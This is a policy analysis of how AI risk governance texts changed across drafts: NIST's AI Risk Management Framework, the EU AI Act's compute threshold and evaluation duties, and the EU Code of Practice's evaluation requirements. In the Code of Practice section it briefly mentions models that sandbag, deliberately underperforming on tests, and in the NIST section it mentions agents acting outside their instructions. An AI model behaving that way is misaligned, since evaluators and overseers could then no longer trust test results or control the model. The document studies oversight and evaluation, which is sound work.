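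| Testing | Three sample categories under "measure" | 7 subcategories | 18 subcategories | 22 subcategories |
| Independent assessment | The mapping team "ideally" includes outsiders | "Ideally", a third party or experts other than front-line developers weigh benefits against risks | Such experts "and/or independent assessors" join regular assessments | Same, with wider consultation "as necessary" |
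| Stopping | Mapping informs decisions "to stop development or to refrain from deployment" | For unacceptable risks, the question is whether to build or deploy "at all" | At the highest risk, work "should cease in a safe manner" until risks are "sufficiently mitigated" | At "unacceptable negative risk levels", work should cease until risks are "sufficiently managed" |

The March draft came closest to a real threshold. NIST defined thresholds as values that establish "concrete decision points and operational limits" and trigger a response. It left the values to others, but said that policies and norms should set them and named regulators among the possible authors. In August it replaced this passage with one on risk tolerance, meaning an organisation's readiness to bear risk in pursuit of its objectives. A company sets its own tolerance in this sense, whereas a regulator can impose a threshold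 on it. The August draft said that policies "can" influence tolerance, while the March draft had said that they "should" set thresholds.

Version 1.0 partly reversed this weakening. NIST now expected organisations to document their risk tolerance as well as determine it. It also added to the safety subcategory the condition that a system's "residual negative risk does not exceed the risk tolerance". This is a threshold requirement, but NIST did not specify the number. Suppose two companies test the same model and find that it gives dangerous help in 3% of attempts. If one company's tolerance is 5% and the other's is 1%, only the first meets the requirement. An outsider would need both the test report and the tolerance to check either result, and NIST did not ask companies to publish the tolerance.

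The testing provisions grew the most. In March, a single sentence covered accuracy, security, privacy, safety, bias and several other properties, all to be measured "qualitatively or quantitatively". By August, most of these had their own entries, and NIST had added a plain statement that AI systems should be tested before deployment and regularly during operation. In January, it added a check on whether the tests themselves were effective. It also changed what has to be demonstrated safe from the "deployed product" to the "system to be deployed", so the evidence has to exist before release.

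Other edits weakened the text. The August draft called for regular evaluation of safety, bias, security and privacy, but version 1.0 kept the word "regularly" only for safety. A company could examine privacy risk once and still match the text. NIST also wrote that testing processes would be "objective, repeatable, or scalable", and the "or" allowed a process to be scalable without being repeatable. The Sixth Circuit had rejected a crash test because it was not repeatable.

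None of the 22 subcategories specifies a particular test or a pass mark. In version 1.0, NIST said this was because there was no consensus on "robust and verifiable measurement methods" and because people could oversimplify or game the existing measures. The NRC had kept its numbers out of licensing on similar grounds. The argument was stronger for NIST, which was writing for everything from hiring software to medical diagnosis, while the NRC was dealing with one kind of machine.

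The provisions on independent assessment weakened more than the table shows. The March draft said that independent assessors should "ideally" judge whether the "Benefits of the AI system outweigh the risks". In August, NIST moved independent assessors to a subcategory on reviewing metrics and controls, where "and/or" let an organisation use only its own staff, as long as they were not front-line developers. The same draft replaced the condition that benefits outweigh risks with a request that assessments of benefits and impacts rest on an analysis of their size and likelihood. Version 1.0 dropped that request too. It also changed "Independent review improves the effectiveness of testing" to "can improve", and made consultation with outside experts and affected communities depend on the organisation's risk tolerance, so a company that tolerates more risk can consult fewer people.

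The framework's language on stopping work on dangerous AI systems became stronger between the concept paper and the August draft. The concept paper mentioned catastrophic risks and the need to ensure "the alignment of ever more powerful advanced AI systems". NIST dropped that passage in March, but in August it brought back the term "catastrophic risks" in the framework's first recommendation to stop developing and deploying a system. The final version of that recommendation, which NIST's *Framing Risk* reproduces, has several small changes. It replaced "highest" with the broader "unacceptable" and presented the listed dangers as examples instead of a complete list, so more systems could qualify. But it also required imminent negative impacts to be "significant" and changed "mitigated" to "managed".

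The last change matters because NIST's list of responses to risk includes transferring it and accepting it. A company that bought insurance, or recorded that it accepted the risk, could more easily say it had managed the risk than that it had mitigated it. The sentence is also in the introductory part of the framework, outside the subcategories. The nearest subcategory calls for deciding whether development or deployment "should proceed", which a company can satisfy by deciding to proceed.

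### What commenters asked for

Companies, academics and professional bodies sent comments. Baeza-Yates, Chen and others wrote *Comments on NIST Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework December 2021 Concept Paper* for the US policy committee of the Association for Computing Machinery. CSER researchers in Cambridge responded to the same concept paper in *Response to NIST AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper*. A UC Berkeley group that had commented at every earlier stage submitted *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 2nd Draft and Initial Draft Playbook*. Amazon Web Services proposed specific changes to the second draft and explained each one.

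Chris McClean annotated both 2022 drafts for the consulting firm Avanade, and several small requests in the margin notes match NIST's later edits. McClean questioned a claim that mapping risks would help companies find "new markets", and the phrase is missing from version 1.0. McClean also objected that prioritisation comes from measuring risk, not from risk tolerance, and NIST then gave prioritisation its own section. After McClean doubted that a self-driving truck would need regular privacy reviews, NIST took "regularly" out of the privacy entry. These matches don't prove that Avanade caused the changes.

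The larger requests had less success. McClean pointed out that NIST had confused thresholds with risk indicators in the March draft. In McClean's example of a customer service chatbot, the number of customers per day who ask for a human is an indicator, and 20 a day could be the threshold at which a manager starts a review. The correction would have been easy, but NIST removed the whole definition. In August, McClean asked for simple guidance on how to set a risk tolerance. In Version 1.0, NIST told organisations to define a reasonable tolerance but didn't explain how. McClean also warned that corporate risk registers record dangers to the company, so adding AI to them could leave out harm to everyone else. NIST kept its advice to integrate AI into enterprise risk management.

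Companies have little reason to fight an outcome added to a voluntary framework, because they can skip it. In a binding rule, each of the 22 testing subcategories would have brought expense and legal risk, giving companies a reason to oppose it. They have reason to oppose even a voluntary numerical limit, since customers, journalists and courts can see who exceeds it. These incentives probably help explain why the framework gained so much detail but no threshold, though NIST's stated reason, the lack of reliable measures, would be enough on its own.

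### The Generative AI Profile and the misuse guidance

A profile applies the framework to a particular technology or setting. The Generative AI Profile, which NIST wrote under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, covers systems that produce text, images and other content. The number of suggested actions fell from more than 400 in the April 2024 draft to just over 200 in the final version that July.

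The list shrank by half, but the count doesn't distinguish actions that NIST deleted from those it merged with near-duplicates. A list of 400 optional actions also gives a small company little idea of where to start. The final profile still suggests that developers set minimum performance thresholds as part of approving a release, and that they plan how to halt a system that poses an unacceptable risk. These suggestions are more concrete than anything in the framework's own subcategories, though the developer again chooses the thresholds.

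On the day it released the final profile, NIST also published the first draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1), which came from the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST. The draft covered the deliberate use of powerful general-purpose models to cause serious harm, for example by developing weapons or attacking computer networks. It set out seven objectives, including measuring the risk of misuse and ensuring that the developer has managed that risk before deployment. Its subject was much narrower than the framework's, so it could be more specific about evaluation.

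The second draft, of January 2025, added an appendix on how to run model evaluations and more detailed guidance on chemical, biological and cyber misuse. It also put more emphasis on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what people can already do with existing tools. Marginal risk is the right measure of whether one release makes the world more dangerous, but it has a weakness as a basis for a threshold. Each new model raises the baseline for the next, so a developer could add a great deal of risk through a series of releases that each add little.

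### New names and new drafts, 2025 and 2026

President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order in January 2025. NIST AI 800-1 apparently never got beyond its second draft. In June 2025 the Department of Commerce renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In July the White House told NIST in its AI Action Plan to remove the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

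If NIST does only that, the provisions on tolerance, safety testing, independent assessment and stopping can stay as they are. NIST is most likely to remove version 1.0's category on workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility, and its subcategory on the environmental impact of training models. But it could change the other provisions in the same revision. In August 2026, its website still carried a notice that an update was in progress, and version 1.0 remains the current text. NIST had expected to hold a formal review by 2028.

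CAISI has changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). US agencies now use "super intelligence" (SI) as their term for AI in general. The new name appears in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for handling AI agents that act outside their instructions during training or testing.

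The centre's recent work has focused on measurement. In January 2026 it published a draft on automated benchmark tests of language models, NIST AI 800-2. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported that in July NIST launched a programme that grades models in selected areas with exclusive data. Developers cannot train their models on data they have not seen. In November the centre asked for comments on another draft, which NIST announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" is the extra ability that a person gains from using AI, for example in making a weapon. Agreed methods for measuring it would remove one of NIST's original reasons for having no thresholds, although someone would still have to decide how much uplift is too much.

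The NIST drafts are public. The White House finalised a separate voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders could not read it or compare its versions.

### Empty, or easy to adopt?

Critics can fairly call the framework empty in one respect, since each company decides for itself what "reasonable risk tolerance" means. A company can follow every subcategory, set a high tolerance, find that its model is dangerous but within that tolerance, and release it. The vague treaties that Abbott and colleagues discuss similarly let the parties interpret their own obligations.

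The defence is that NIST was writing a common procedure to which others could add the limits. Faegre Drinker's *NIST Releases New Draft of Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework for Comment* (2022), a law firm post, pointed out that earlier NIST frameworks had already served as a basis for binding rules, such as New York's 2017 cybersecurity regulation for financial companies. In version 1.0, NIST tells organisations to follow their own sector's risk criteria where these exist, and some regulators are now writing them. OCC (2026), guidance from the US bank regulator for its examiners, contains illustrative risk tiers for banks' use of AI. A single national numerical limit could not have served banks, hospitals and chatbot developers, and companies might have refused to use a framework that tried to impose one.

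However, adopting the framework in a law or contract does not by itself make it more specific. Under a Texas law in force since January 2026, a company that finds its own violation through an internal review can avoid liability if it "substantially complies" with the latest version of the Generative AI Profile. The profile is still a list of some 200 suggestions, so a court will have to decide how many a company must follow to qualify. A contract that requires a supplier to "follow the NIST framework" is similarly unclear unless the buyer adds a tolerance and a test.

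NIST had good reasons in 2023 not to choose a limit for everyone, but it could still have asked each organisation to publish the limit it had chosen and the test results it compared with that limit. Adding a subcategory for this would have let outsiders check the safety requirement in version 1.0.

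## 2021 to 2024: how model evaluation and a compute threshold entered the EU AI Act

NIST left it to others to set numbers, and the EU's legislators put one into law. A developer that uses more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a general-purpose AI model must normally evaluate the model and reduce the risks it finds. The threshold determines which developers have these duties, but it doesn't define how much risk is acceptable. Negotiators agreed on it in closed meetings in December 2023, and the Council marked its working notes "LIMITE", for restricted circulation. Enough of those notes are now public to show how the wording changed from week to week.

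### From no models to all models

The Commission's April 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by use. It banned a few uses, set strict requirements for "high-risk" ones such as screening job applicants, and placed few requirements on the rest. A language model that can draft letters, write code and answer medical questions has no single use, so it fitted poorly into this scheme. The Council and Parliament later added the chapter on general-purpose models, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service.

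The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), its position of December that year, covered systems that the provider (usually the developer) "intended" to perform generally applicable functions, such as translation. Some of the high-risk requirements would apply to these systems, but only after the Commission adopted a further act specifying how. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *An EU AI Act that works for people and society* (2023) criticised an exemption in Article 4c as a loophole that let developers escape responsibility with a standard legal disclaimer.

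Parliament went much further in June 2023. Its Article 28b imposed duties on providers of all foundation models (large models that others can adapt to many tasks), whatever their risk category (Taylor Wessing, *AI Act at risk*, 2023). Providers would have had to identify and reduce reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. They would also have had to assess the model's performance and safety by "appropriate methods such as" model evaluation with independent experts. Because of the words "such as", model evaluation with independent experts was only an example, and a provider could have chosen another method. Providers would also have had to describe the model's test performance in a public EU database.

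Bruegel's *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence* argued that applying every duty in full to every provider was unnecessary and could entrench OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Such objections led the negotiators towards tiered duties.

| Version | Models covered | Model evaluation | Outside experts | Risk mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | No separate rules for general-purpose models | None | None | None |
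| Council, December 2022 | General-purpose systems that could serve high-risk uses | Left to a later act | No separate duty | Left to a later act |
| Parliament, June 2023 | All foundation models | An example of an assessment method | Part of the same example | All models |
| Council presidency, 17 October 2023 | All, with extra duties for "very capable" models and widely used systems | All models | Required for the upper groups | Upper groups |
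| Council presidency, 28 November 2023 | All, with extra duties above 10²⁶ operations or 10,000 business users | All models | No duty | Upper tier |
| Negotiating text, 6 December 2023 | All, with extra duties above 10²⁵ operations | Upper tier, with adversarial testing | No duty | Upper tier |
| Final Act, 2024 | Same | Same | No duty, but a recital mentions them | Same |

### How the evaluation duty moved

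Spain held the Council's rotating presidency in late 2023 and wrote the compromise proposals. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note of 17 October, contains Spain's first plan. All providers would have to evaluate their models with standardised protocols before release. Providers of "very capable" models would also need regular red-teaming, in which outside testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. A new AI Office would vet these testers and receive their results. After release, independent auditors or researchers would check compliance with the transparency duties. No other version required so much external evaluation, though the note was an outline without draft legal text.

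The requirement for external testers lasted three weeks, until the presidency proposed a version on 7 November that would have let developers use their own staff. It called for adversarial evaluations by "internal or qualified external red teams", according to Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023). In a second note, dated 28 November by the Council of the EU, the presidency dropped the red-teaming duty and described the remaining obligations as "very limited". Evaluation was still the first duty on its list for all providers.

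Eight days later, that duty applied only to the upper tier, models with systemic risk. The *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023) repeats the November text's sentence on evaluation but places it under the obligations for those models. Other providers only had to keep technical documentation that included "the results of its evaluation". The Act no longer clearly requires them to run an evaluation, and without one they have no results to record.

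Public disclosure also shrank. Providers would no longer enter test performance in a public database, but would give their documentation to the authorities on request. The public would get a summary of the training content and the Commission's list of systemic-risk models.

For the most powerful models, though, the December text was stricter than the November one. Negotiators lowered the compute threshold by a factor of ten and added adversarial testing, but did not restore the outside testers. They also changed having 10,000 business users from an automatic trigger to one of the criteria the Commission can use when it designates a model itself. The evaluation duty therefore covered fewer models than in November.

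### The push for self-regulation

During these revisions, France, Germany and Italy opposed the tiers. Agence Europe's *AI Act, EU Member States to meet on 23 November* reported a deadlock. According to Stanford CRFM (2023), a research centre on foundation models, the three governments wanted "mandatory self-regulation" with minimal requirements. Their joint paper proposed codes of conduct and model cards (short descriptions of what a model can and cannot do), with no sanctions at first. The French developer Mistral AI had complained loudly about the cost of compliance.

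Part of the three governments' approach survived. Providers can use a code of practice to show that they comply, and the evaluation duty does not apply to most models. The code was not solely their idea, because the October note had already proposed a voluntary one for the most capable models. The November text came closest to their approach. It would have given signatories of an approved code a presumption of conformity and allowed other providers to cite "self- or co-regulatory instruments". The December text removed that phrase and reserved the presumption for harmonised standards, but providers could still "rely on" a code until a standard existed.

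Parliament's approach prevailed only in part. The binding duties for the upper tier also survived, which is why Agence Europe concluded after the final talks that the approach "seems to have prevailed", but Parliament lost its uniform duties and its public register of foundation models. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* more fairly credits Parliament with much of the substance and the Council with the structure, and traces other elements to the EU's laws on digital platforms and markets.

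### How the compute presumption works

A floating-point operation is a single calculation, such as a multiplication, on numbers stored in a form of scientific notation. Article 51 of the Act counts the "cumulative amount of computation" used to train a model. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, includes computation for pre-training, generating synthetic training data and fine-tuning. Computation used to answer customers' questions after release does not count.

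The usual estimate for a language model is six times its number of parameters (the adjustable values inside it) times the number of tokens (pieces of words) in its training data. Each parameter needs about two operations to process a token and four more to learn from it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept this method as well as one based on the number of chips and how long they ran. For two hypothetical models that each train on 15 trillion tokens, one with 400 billion parameters and one with 70 billion, it gives:

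6 × 400 billion × 15 trillion = 3.6 × 10²⁵

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴

Only the larger model crosses the compute threshold. The Act then presumes that it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This presumption is based on the amount of compute used in training and doesn't require anyone to find the model dangerous first.

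Under the recital reproduced by Hannes Snellman, the provider must notify the authorities within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that the model will meet it. In the notification, it can argue that the model's specific characteristics mean it "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) says this argument must rest on the model's capabilities. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays in the upper tier. The Commission can also place a model below the threshold in the upper tier, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, using criteria that include benchmark results, autonomy and number of users.

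The Commission can change the compute threshold without a new law. Under the November text, it would have done so through implementing acts, which give national governments more control. The final Act uses delegated acts, which Parliament or the Council can block. The Commission "shall adopt" amendments "when necessary" for the thresholds to reflect the state of the art, though it largely decides when a change is necessary. The European Commission's *Article 51*, current to 27 July 2026, still has 10²⁵, even though legislators had amended other parts of the Act by then.

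### Is a crude trigger good enough?

The October note explained that negotiators turned to compute because they had no tools to predict or measure the capabilities they were worried about. Compute is easier to measure. A developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, and two outsiders with the same records of chips and running time would get similar answers. The NRC's staff had preferred core damage frequency to estimated deaths for much the same reason. A compute threshold also spares smaller developers, an advantage that RCG stressed in a position paper during the talks. A harmless model that exceeds the threshold isn't banned, but its developer has to evaluate it or rebut the classification.

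Google (2023), which had an obvious interest in the outcome, warned in an October paper that it is difficult to approximate a model's risk from its size. Stanford CRFM's alternative was a tier based on demonstrated impact, which could be measured by numbers of paying customers, downstream applications or queries, for example. These measures are closer to actual harm, but most can be counted only after release, and a model could help someone build a weapon before it had many customers.

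The stronger objection is that the threshold goes out of date. The presidency acknowledged in October 2023 that its proxy came from recent research on language models alone, and that it would need updating as models became more efficient. By December 2026, better training methods and data let developers reach a given level of capability with far less computation than in 2023. If the amount needed fell by two-thirds each year, a capability that took 10²⁵ operations in December 2023 would take about 4 × 10²³ three years later. Developers can also improve a finished model's answers by using more computation on each question, and Article 51 does not count that computation.

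Letting older capabilities fall below the threshold is partly reasonable, because the Act is aimed at the most advanced models. But a model that can help with a cyberattack can still cause harm after a better one exists. The Commission can designate such models individually, though it then has to make the case itself, which the presumption was supposed to make unnecessary. Compute would be a poor measure of how dangerous a model is, but it is still a sensible way to decide whose models to examine first, as long as the Commission uses its other powers.

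### Did the negotiators reject external assessment?

In 2025 the technology industry objected to external assessments in a draft of the Code of Practice. The Disruptive Competition Project's *How to Finalise the GPAI Code* argued that mandatory external assessments "were already explicitly rejected during the AI Act negotiations". The record supports the claim that negotiators considered and left out such a requirement. The presidency proposed it in October 2023, made it optional in early November and dropped it by the end of the month.

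These documents do not show that external assessment was "explicitly rejected", since none records a vote against it or a reason for removing it. The negotiators may have thought it too costly, or too vague to put into law. Hub France IA (2024), an industry group, complained that the plan for vetted testers was "not sufficiently clear". The final Act also provides for outside evaluation. Recital 114, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, refers to adversarial testing "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing", and Article 92 lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. Industry could fairly argue that a code should not impose on every provider a duty that the legislators had left out, but "as appropriate" also gave the Code's drafters a basis for specifying when a provider should use external testers.

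### The wording that later drafters inherited

The duties in Article 55 concern "systemic risk", which the negotiators redefined several times. In November it meant a potential for serious harm to "products, capital and services and the society as a whole". The December text required both a significant market impact due to the model's reach and actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society. The final definition, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, changed that "and" to "or", so a dangerous model with few users can qualify. The risk must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain" and be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. A provider could therefore argue that a danger that weaker models also pose falls outside the definition.

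Under Article 55(1), providers of models with systemic risk "shall":

- (a) "perform model evaluation" with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including documented adversarial testing to identify and mitigate systemic risks
- (b) "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level", including their sources, whether they stem from development, release or use
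- (c) track, document and report serious incidents "without undue delay"
- (d) ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure

The verb is as strong as it can be, but the Act does not define "model evaluation" or name any protocols. It also does not specify how much elicitation an evaluation needs, how often the provider must repeat the evaluation, or who decides what counts as the state of the art. Point (b) does not set a level of risk at which mitigation is sufficient, or one at which a provider must withhold the model. A provider that finds a serious danger, reduces it slightly and releases the model could argue that it has complied.

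## November 2024 to July 2025: evaluation requirements in the drafts of the EU Code of Practice

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, but it doesn't specify how much testing is enough. The thirteen independent experts who chaired the working groups for the Code of Practice had to decide that. Oliver, Peukert and colleagues' *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) appeared on 14 November, followed by their *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) on 19 December and their *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) on 11 March. The final text, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), appeared on 10 July, and nine of the thirteen wrote its safety chapter.

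The drafters attached notes explaining most of their changes to the second and third drafts. The final text has no such notes, so the reasons for the last round of edits are harder to establish. The verbs also changed, without altering what signatories (the developers that sign the Code) promise to do. Signatories "commit to" an action in the second draft, "shall" take it in the third and "will" take it in the final text.

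The first draft was mostly an outline. It required continuous assessment and "best-in-class evaluation practices", according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published first draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). The drafters planned to add key performance indicators (KPIs), which are numbers with targets, to show whether a signatory had carried out each measure. They said KPIs should be "robust to circumvention or misspecification" and should avoid unnecessary proxies, or indirect measurements.

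### The targets of December 2024

The second draft contained 18 KPIs on collecting evidence and repeating tests. Many of them set a higher target for the most serious risk tiers, the levels of danger that each developer defines for its own models. The main ones were:

| Measure | What the KPI counted | Target for the highest tier | Target for lower tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4 | Evaluations re-run every six months | 100% | 50% |
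| 10.2 | Evaluations that are state of the art | 80% | 50% |
| 10.3 | Evaluations that have been reproduced | 50% | None |
| 10.3 | Evaluations with high internal and external validity | 75% | 75% |
| 10.3 | Evaluations with reported uncertainty | 100% | 100% |
| 10.4 | Engineering hours spent on elicitation, relative to the largest non-safety project | 75% | 33% |
| 10.12 | Risks that the developer monitors after release | 75%, by at least three methods | 50%, by at least one method |

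Most of these percentages applied to the evaluations in the Model Report, in which the developer reports a model's risks to the AI Office. An evaluation has internal validity if its result is accurate for the test setting, and external validity if the result carries over to real use. Other KPIs asked large developers to spend 10% of their research hours on exploratory safety work and to share three new testing tools, each with at least five other organisations.

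The targets were less exact than they looked. Under Measure 10.2, a method was state of the art if "the majority of AI safety researchers" would accept it as among the best indicators of what a model can do. Nobody polls these researchers, so two outsiders could assess the same Model Report and get different percentages. The KPIs on re-runs and reproduction were easier to check because they depended on whether an evaluation had been run again.

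The KPIs' legal weight was also unclear. The drafters called them preliminary and labelled most of them "potential". They later wrote that some readers had mistaken the KPIs on companies' internal responsibilities for compulsory ones. Treating the 18 targets as settled duties would therefore overstate how much developers gained from their removal.

### Would developers have gamed the targets?

The third draft had no KPIs, and the drafters told readers not to expect any in the final Code. They said they had removed most of the evaluation KPIs because the numbers were "vulnerable to specification gaming". A developer games a specification when it meets a measure as written but defeats its purpose.

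The concern is easy to justify for the 80% target. If a developer has five evaluations for its most serious risk and three are state of the art, it scores 60%. Dropping the other two from the Model Report raises the score to 100%, although the AI Office then sees less evidence. The target for reproduction has a similar weakness. A developer could have someone repeat its cheap multiple-choice tests and leave out an expensive study of whether the model helps people make a weapon.

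The drafters did not use this argument against the elicitation targets. They wrote that counting engineering hours seemed inappropriate for the size and structure of many developers and "would not be sufficient either". But a developer could have gamed these targets as well. Imagine one whose largest non-safety project is a coding product that takes 40,000 engineering hours. To reach 75%, it would need to spend 30,000 hours on elicitation, and it has spent 6,000:

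6,000 ÷ 40,000 = 15%

The developer now splits the coding product into four projects of 10,000 hours each. It also relabels 1,500 hours of ordinary commercial fine-tuning as elicitation, since engineers use many of the same techniques for both:

(6,000 + 1,500) ÷ 10,000 = 75%

The developer has met the target without doing any more to find out what its model can do. The KPI also did not specify whether the "average percentage" of hours meant the total for all evaluations or the average for each one. On the second reading, a developer with ten evaluations would have to spend 7.5 times as many hours on elicitation as on its largest product.

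The drafters could have prevented some of this with better definitions, such as by telling developers to choose the comparison project before training and to keep time records for the AI Office. The other problem they identified would have remained, because hours measure effort and a team can spend 30,000 hours on poor prompts. The case for deleting this KPI was therefore strong.

The case for dropping the requirement was weaker for reproduction. An outsider can confirm whether another team obtained the same result. The drafters could also have stopped developers from choosing only easy tests by requiring them to have the evaluations behind the release decision reproduced. The Supreme Court's reasoning about detachable seat belts applies here too, since a loophole is a reason to close it and doesn't by itself justify dropping the requirement.

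### Rigour, elicitation and the people who run the tests

The drafters wrote that they had "sharpened the reporting Commitments" in place of the KPIs. They also rewrote the measures on evaluation quality, several of which became more specific in March 2025 and then less specific in July.

Under the December draft, signatories would aim for the standards of scientific peer review and try to have their key results on the most severe risks reviewed as thoroughly as a submission to a major machine learning conference. Measure II.4.5 of the third draft required results reported to the AI Office to be at least as rigorous as a paper accepted by such a conference, or by a journal in the top quarter of its field by impact factor. The drafters conceded that existing scientific standards "might not be flawless" but thought them a suitable starting point. Reviewers often disagree about which papers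 to accept, so the test was imprecise, but it gave the AI Office an external standard to compare a company's results against.

The final Code of Practice no longer includes the comparison. Appendix 3.1 requires "high scientific and technical rigour", which means internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. The glossary lists ways to show each of these, such as large enough samples, repeated runs and reproduction by independent third parties. None of these methods is compulsory, and the Code sets no minimum share of evaluations that must be reproduced.

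The definition of "state of the art" changed in every version. In March, a standard based on the majority of AI safety researchers was replaced with "relevant industry consensus" or guidance from the AI Office. This could have let developers set the standard among themselves, at least until the AI Office wrote some guidance. The final text defines "best practice" as what providers of these models accept as the best available, and the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology that "goes beyond best practice". A developer can no longer satisfy the definition by pointing to what its competitors do, and it must be able to justify its choice of methods if the AI Office asks. But the text doesn't specify how to identify the forefront, and a recital allows a less advanced method where it can conclusively rule out a risk.

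The December draft went into the most detail on elicitation. Under Measure 10.4, testers had to match the best-known combination of techniques for the model or for comparable ones. For the most severe risks, developers would roughly match the effort they put into their leading non-safety research projects. The March draft replaced this with a level of elicitation "appropriate and proportionate" to the risk, which should still reveal the upper limit of what the model could do now or in the foreseeable future. It added that some people who might misuse a model would be unable to draw out its full ability.

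Appendix 3.2 of the final text omits that limit. Testers must use at least state-of-the-art techniques to keep the risk of underestimating the model's capabilities low. At a minimum, they must match the skills of likely misusers and the tools the model will have in ordinary use. They must also guard against sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. Matching likely misusers is sensible, but the result depends on whom the developer has in mind. A developer that expects a lone amateur will test less thoroughly than one that expects a well-funded criminal group, and both can claim to have followed the appendix.

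The provisions on evaluators developed differently. The December draft asked for teams with "the necessary qualifications". Measure II.4.11 of the third draft required several members of each team to meet at least one of three criteria:

- a relevant PhD, recognised peer-reviewed publications or equivalent experience
- having designed a published, peer-reviewed or widely used evaluation of the risk
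- three years of applied work in a directly relevant field

The final text keeps nearly the same list but calls the qualifications "indicative". If a field is too new for anyone to have three years' experience in it, the text also accepts equivalent experience from study or neighbouring fields. An outsider can still compare a team with the list, but a team that falls short has not necessarily broken the Code.

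The access requirements changed in a similar way. The December draft committed signatories to giving evaluators enough access and to working towards letting more of them examine a model's internal workings. The March draft listed what evaluators should get where necessary: permission to fine-tune the model, its raw output scores, its written reasoning, a version without safeguards and high limits on the number of queries. Where a case-by-case assessment showed a need, they could also inspect the model's weights and its activations, the values it computes internally. Developers were to grant the lowest level of access that still allowed rigorous testing, because each extra permission makes theft or misuse easier. The final text, from July, adds gradients, the signals that engineers use to adjust a model during training, but gives evaluators the listed items only "as appropriate". It no longer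 lists fine-tuning as a form of access, although it does name it as an elicitation technique.

The requirement on testing time became clearer with each draft. The December draft called for "enough time". The March draft suggested that at least 20 business days "could" indicate that evaluators had enough time for most risks and methods. The final text says that such a period "is appropriate" for most of them. The 20 days are still an example, but a developer that gave its evaluators three days would now have to explain why its case was unusual. The final text also drops the March draft's link between the time needed and how closely the tested model resembled the one due for release.

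The July text brought the largest improvement for anyone checking the evaluations. Measure 7.3 requires the Model Report to contain all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, with a description of the tasks, the scoring and the elicitation. The report must also include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The third draft had called on developers to document and explain their evaluations, but not to hand over samples. The AI Office can use the samples to check whether a model failed a task or a software fault stopped it.

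Five samples will often miss a problem, though. If a bug spoils 5% of the runs, the chance that at least one of five random samples shows it is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Raising that chance to 95% would take 59 samples. The public has no right to see any of the samples, but the AI Office can ask for a "sufficiently large number", so the five work best as a first look.

### External evaluation

The AI Act's negotiators had dropped the duty to use outside testers, leaving only a recital that mentions them. The Code's drafters brought it back in the first draft, where Measure 17, on outside assessments of risks and mitigations, called for sufficient independent expert testing. Some respondents wanted a stricter rule, while others wanted no obligation.

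As a compromise, Measure 16.1 of the second draft required qualified outsiders to assess a systemic risk before release if the developer could not show that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the EU market. It also required this if the developer lacked the expertise or information to do the assessment itself, for example because the work required secret national security information. Developers had told the drafters that there were too few evaluators and that the measure could turn into a system of prior approval. The drafters replied that a developer could disagree with the assessors' recommendations if it recorded the disagreement in the Model Report. A developer that searched in good faith and found no qualified assessor could rely on its own staff.

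Measure II.11.1 in the third draft tightened the rules on external assessment less than its wording suggests. It required external assessment of all the systemic risks a developer had identified unless the model was similar to a safe one, but the December draft had already made external assessment the rule for any model whose developer could not show that it added no risk. The drafters also dropped the second situation, a lack of relevant expertise, so a developer without that expertise no longer needed external assessors if its model was similar to a safe one. They delayed the duty until 2 November 2025 to give developers time to find assessors.

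The final duty is in Appendix 3.5. For each systemic risk, "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" must test the model in addition to the developer's own staff. There are two exceptions:

- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model.
- The developer failed to appoint a qualified evaluator despite searching early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notifying those it identified.

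The March draft had a separate commitment on outside assessment. In the final text, none of the ten commitment headings mentions it, but Appendix 3 still requires it, and the appendix binds signatories because Measure 3.2 requires them to evaluate models as it specifies. The requirement is narrower, however. The March draft required outsiders to assess the risk, "including model evaluations", whereas the final text requires them only to run the evaluations. The developer can judge how likely and how severe the harm would be without outside assessors.

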